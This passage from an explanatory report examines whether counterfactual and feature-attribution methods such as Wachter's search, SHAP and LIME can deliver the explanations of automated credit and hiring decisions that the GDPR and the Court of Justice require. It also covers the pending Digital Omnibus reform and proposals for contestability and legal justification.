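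Others thought the institutions were moving too fast. The June note records that many governments were troubled by the lack of an impact assessment, a study of a law's likely effects. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council postponed its agreement at the end of June after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. Industry associations welcomed the delay. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia eventually voted against the Council's position, and that trade unions, consumer organisations and civil rights groups had criticised the Commission's plans.

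The heads of government wanted agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, but the European Parliament is not due to settle its position until February 2027. Only then can it start negotiating the final text with the Council. Until the new law takes effect, Articles 12, 13, 15 and 22 apply as they stand.

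## Can the available technical explanations deliver what the law asks for?

The Court of Justice ruled in CK's case that an explanation must let a person understand how the controller used her data and help her contest the result.

A lender that uses a simple formula can explain its decisions in a letter. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that financial institutions often choose simple models because their staff find them easier to work with. A large neural network has too many weights for anyone to follow, so a lender that uses one needs another program to explain the network's decisions. The best-known programs of this kind either search for a counterfactual, meaning a change in the facts that would have changed the result, or estimate how much each fact contributed to the result.

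### Searching for the smallest change

When a company trains a model, it normally keeps the training data fixed and adjusts the weights until the predictions fit. Wachter and colleagues turned this around in their 2017 paper on counterfactuals. They keep the weights fixed and adjust one person's data until the model gives the result she wanted. The program looks for the altered data that make this sum as small as possible:

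> λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the person's real data, x′ for the altered data, f for the model and y′ for the result she wanted. The squared term is large if the altered data would still give the wrong result. The distance d measures how far the altered data are from the real data. Without it, the program might describe a millionaire whom the lender would accept at once, which would tell the applicant very little. The number λ controls how much the squared term counts. The program raises λ in steps and repeats the search until the result is close enough to y′. (Formally, it minimises the sum over x′ and maximises it over λ.)

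The search can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best solution. The other solutions can serve as additional counterfactuals.

A great deal depends on how the program measures distance, because euros of income and years at an address have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest this measure:

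> d(x, x′) = the sum, over every feature k, of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

A feature is one type of data, such as income. The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much people usually differ on a feature. It is the median of the gaps between each person's value and the median value. A €5,000 change in income adds 0.5 to the distance if the MAD for income is €10,000, but 5 if the MAD is €1,000.

Because this measure adds up the sizes of the changes rather than their squares, it tends to select counterfactuals that alter few features. Suppose two features affect the result equally and the applicant needs two units of change in total. With squares, changing each feature by one unit gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2, while changing one feature by two units gives 4, so the program splits the change between them. Without squares, both options give 2. If one feature has slightly more effect per unit than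 the other, changing that feature alone gives the smallest total. The applicant then gets a short message that she can understand and check.

### What the law-school experiment showed

Wachter and colleagues compared several distance measures when they generated counterfactuals for the five law students. With plain squared distances, the program produced race values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data recorded race only as 0 for white and 1 for Black. After Wachter and colleagues restricted race to 0 or 1, the program produced earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, which no student could have. It changed grades rather than exam scores because grades vary over a much narrower range, so even a drastic change in them counted as a small distance.

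With the measure based on the MAD, the program did not change any of the five students' grade averages. It changed only the exam score for the three white students, and both the exam score and race for the two Black students. One of the Black students, who had scored 28 in the exam, would have received an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and the student's race had been different.

These were the nearest counterfactuals the program found, so they show the network's bias but do not prove that a higher exam score alone would not have been enough. The experiment was a small demonstration, and a lender may hold hundreds of facts about each applicant. In another test, with eight medical facts about women at risk of diabetes, each of the three explanations that Wachter and colleagues print changed only one or two facts.

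The program also treats facts as independent of each other. It might propose a higher income without accounting for the effect on the applicant's savings. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reports the criticism that people may therefore get advice they can't follow. Wachter and colleagues reply that independence is a sensible assumption when someone is looking for mistakes in her data. If a clerk mistypes her income, her recorded savings stay the same. This is a good defence of the assumption when someone wants to contest a decision, but it doesn't help someone planning her next application.

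### Scoring each fact's contribution

Feature attribution estimates how far each fact pushed a result up or down. A popular method called SHAP gives every fact a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the person's result and an average one. SHAP calculates each number from how much the prediction changes when that fact is added to the ones already known, averaged over the different orders in which the facts could be added. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the person's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. A lender could use either to tell an applicant that a missed payment counted most against her, much as the invented lender's letter did. But she couldn't tell from a list of contributions what change would have been enough for the lender to accept her.

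### Who chooses the explanation?

One refusal can have many true counterfactuals. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections over personality tests led to a discrimination lawsuit. Perhaps an employer would have hired him if he had done better on the test, and would also have hired him if he had held a PhD. Only the counterfactual about the test would be useful to him, because it could support his claim of discrimination.

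Programs that generate counterfactuals often favour changes a person can make, such as gaining work experience. This helps with a future application, but someone who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the decision depended on characteristics she can't easily change, such as race, sex or age. A program that leaves these out because they aren't actionable would hide the evidence most useful to her.

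Checking properly for discrimination can also require many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote imagine an employer whose model would reject an applicant if she were white or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. Changing one characteristic at a time would miss this discrimination. With five characteristics that each have only two values, there are 31 combinations of changes to test.

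A controller that may face a complaint has little reason to look for the most damaging explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. The setting is cooperative when a company builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and wants the doctors who use it to find its mistakes. It is adversarial when a bank has refused a loan and doesn't want to help the applicant prove discrimination. By their argument, Langenbucher and Bauer's warning about hand-picked counterfactuals applies equally to SHAP and LIME, because those methods also leave the bank room for choice.

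This argument shows that a bank could do this, but not how often banks do. The interests of banks and applicants also don't always conflict. A bank loses business when it refuses reliable borrowers, so it may be glad to learn that it has recorded someone's income wrongly. Their interests conflict most when an explanation would reveal unlawful treatment, which is also when the applicant most needs an honest explanation.

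Huang and Grote propose letting people ask their own questions. An applicant could change her data on a screen and see what the model would have decided, perhaps with help from a case worker who knew the system and the law. Behm could ask about his test result, and the employer could not steer him towards the PhD. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers might let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data.

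Bordt and colleagues argue that an outsider can at most check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to check more would do better to test the decisions directly. Huang and Grote's proposal gives the applicant a small part of that access, but she would still have to trust that the screen ran the same model that rejected her. A data protection authority would be better placed to verify this.

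Huang and Grote warn against treating counterfactuals as a "low-cost, standalone solution", even with these additions. Counterfactuals were originally attractive partly because controllers could produce them cheaply without opening up their models. Controllers lose much of that advantage if they also have to provide a query service and pay for case workers.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

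Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove a more general limit. They judge a lender's decisions by its own rule. Suppose the lender accepts anyone whose data imply more than a 90% chance of repayment. If an applicant's data really imply 95% and the model refuses her, the decision is wrong. They examine whether three common methods could reveal such a mistake, assuming that the applicant's common-sense expectations are correct.

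| Method | What it tells the applicant | What might look wrong to her | What follows if she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Similar data that would have led to the opposite decision | Someone almost identical would have got the loan | The model decides wrongly for her or for someone similar |
| LIME | The direction in which each fact pushed the prediction | Asking for a larger loan improved her chances | The model's estimate is off for someone similar, perhaps without changing any decision |
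| Anchors | A set of facts that nearly always produces the same decision for people like her | The model treats certain facts as enough to refuse her, although she has others that should be enough to accept her | The model decides wrongly for someone similar |

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns €30,000 and tells her that €30,100 would have been enough. If people with such similar incomes ought to get the same decision, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake could be accepting the person who earns €30,100. The different decisions might also be justified, since small differences sometimes matter. For example, a lender can have good reason to refuse someone aged 17 and accept someone aged 18.

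The proofs use a stricter standard than the GDPR, which doesn't require a person to prove that a decision is wrong before asking a human to review it under Article 22(3). Huang and Grote require only enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to justify a review, which a counterfactual can sometimes provide. The proofs matter more once the review begins. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so evidence of an error about someone similar gives the reviewer little reason to reverse this refusal.

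Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately set discrimination aside. If an applicant learns that the lender would have accepted her had she been white, she can object to the decision even if the model estimated her chance of repayment correctly. Their result therefore doesn't rule out using counterfactuals to reveal discrimination, which may be the best use of them.

### Evidence that could change the outcome

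Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people other kinds of evidence. The simplest is the data the lender used, together with a way to test corrected values. If the record contains someone else's debt and the model would accept the applicant without it, she has a strong case. Huang and Grote agree that showing people their records is a better way to find such errors than relying on a counterfactual that happens to reveal them.

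A person may also have relevant evidence that the model did not use. If a program flags a student's work for cheating, she could produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, decisions based on more evidence are on average at least as accurate as those based on less. In practice, the controller usually has no model that can process the new evidence, so a human has to judge it.

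An explanation can help someone see which evidence to offer. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun. The counterfactual explanation is that the model would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. The explanation shows him what to argue about, though it doesn't prove the prediction wrong. He needs a lot of medical knowledge to notice this, which is one reason Huang and Grote want case workers.

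The most technical proposal concerns disagreement between models. Training a model involves some choices that the data can't settle, such as the random numbers it starts from. A lender could repeat the training with other reasonable choices and get 100 equally well-supported models. Suppose 70 of them would refuse an applicant and 30 would accept her. If her data justify a loan, 70 models are wrong about her, and if they don't, 30 are. Either way, the lender's method of building models has at least about a 30% chance of misjudging someone with her data. This assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

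The applicant would want to know that 30 equally good models would have accepted her. But that figure describes the lender's method and doesn't show that her refusal was a mistake, and most of the models would have refused her too. Disagreement between models is therefore weaker evidence for reversing a decision than a corrected record, though it is a good reason for a human to look at the case again.

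Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. Their argument is convincing for people's own data, which the right of access covers, and for the chance to submit new evidence, which fits the right to express a point of view. It is more doubtful for letting people query the model. In paragraph 62 of its judgment, the Court suggested telling CK how different data would have changed her result, but the controller could do that without letting her choose the questions. The argument seems weakest for disclosing disagreement between models, because the Court required an account of the procedure "actually applied", and the lender never applied the other 99 models.

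Training extra models, answering queries and reviewing new evidence would also cost money, and queries might expose business secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this, but question whether a company should automate decisions at all if it can't support the people who contest them.

### What legal experts thought of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed explanations of automated credit decisions to academics and practitioners who work on law and AI. The explanations included SHAP scores and comparisons with similar applicants who had received a different result. State and colleagues collected nine valid questionnaires, interviewed six legal professionals and sorted the answers by theme.

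The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, which is close to the test the Court adopted soon afterwards. With so few participants, all selected for their expertise, the study can't show how common these views are. It also didn't test whether rejected borrowers could use the explanations. Still, it is a bad sign that experts had trouble understanding them.

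Part of the problem may be that researchers rarely define what an explanation should achieve, which makes their methods difficult to test against a legal standard. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, used a language model to survey 617 papers on the subject from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined any goal for explainability.

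In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues worked out what explanation methods would need to provide under several areas of European law, including data protection, product safety and liability. A later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

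### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Górski doubts that better technical explanations would be enough. He calls the present situation a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with transparency rules without telling people anything they can use. An explanation may disclose too little, such as only that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no account of how they relate to the person's situation. He argues this from legal analysis and experience of developing explainable systems, and doesn't measure how often companies give such explanations.

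Górski wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification as well as a technical account. He borrows a distinction from philosophy between how someone reaches a conclusion and how she defends it. A judge may begin with a hunch, but she must give legal reasons that others can examine. Similarly, an applicant can learn from a SHAP score that her age counted heavily against her, but not whether the lender was entitled to consider her age.

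For consumer loans, part of the standard already exists. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. In its justification, a lender could explain why each type of data met that requirement, and the applicant could dispute the explanation without understanding the model.

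A lender could write a respectable justification that had nothing to do with its model's decision. The Court's words "actually applied" rule out such a justification as a complete answer. Górski's proposal avoids this problem as long as the lender also gives a truthful account of the decision.

*An Uninterpretable Right* goes further, arguing that rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading because legal and machine reasoning do not match. This argument is more plausible for a large network than for the simple models that many lenders use, because a lender that calculates a score with a short formula can give the actual reasons for it.

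### Does an explanation lead to a better decision?

Edwards and Veale raised a more practical doubt in their 2017 paper *Slave to the Algorithm?*, which was that the search for a right to an explanation would encourage a "transparency fallacy", the belief that people can protect themselves once they have enough information. Many people lack the time, money or expertise to act on that information. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that don't depend on individual complaints, such as assessing a system's risks before using it and having outsiders certify it.

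The cases so far support them to some extent. CK spent years pursuing an explanation over a €10 contract, and a union and a campaign group backed the Uber and Ola drivers. Few people would go to such trouble over one refusal. But the drivers' cases show that individual requests can expose practices that affect many others.

Huang and Grote object that leaving everything to experts and regulators would deprive people of any part in decisions about themselves. But Edwards and Veale did see promise in individual explanations that let a person explore how a model behaves around her own data, which is close to what Huang and Grote now propose.

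### Decisions made with language models

The usual explanation methods work best when a controller holds a person's data as a table of separate facts. A language model given a job applicant's CV and covering letter works from free text instead. An employer can still test whether a sentence in the letter mattered by removing it and running the model again, but if the model's output is partly random, the employer will have to repeat the test several times.

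A language model can also write a fluent explanation of its own recommendation. The explanation may meet the plain-language requirement, but it is more text generated by the model and may not describe what produced the recommendation. If it cites a two-year gap in the applicant's employment, the employer can fill the gap in a copy of the CV and run the model again. If the model still recommends rejection, the gap wasn't decisive, and the employer shouldn't tell the applicant that it was.
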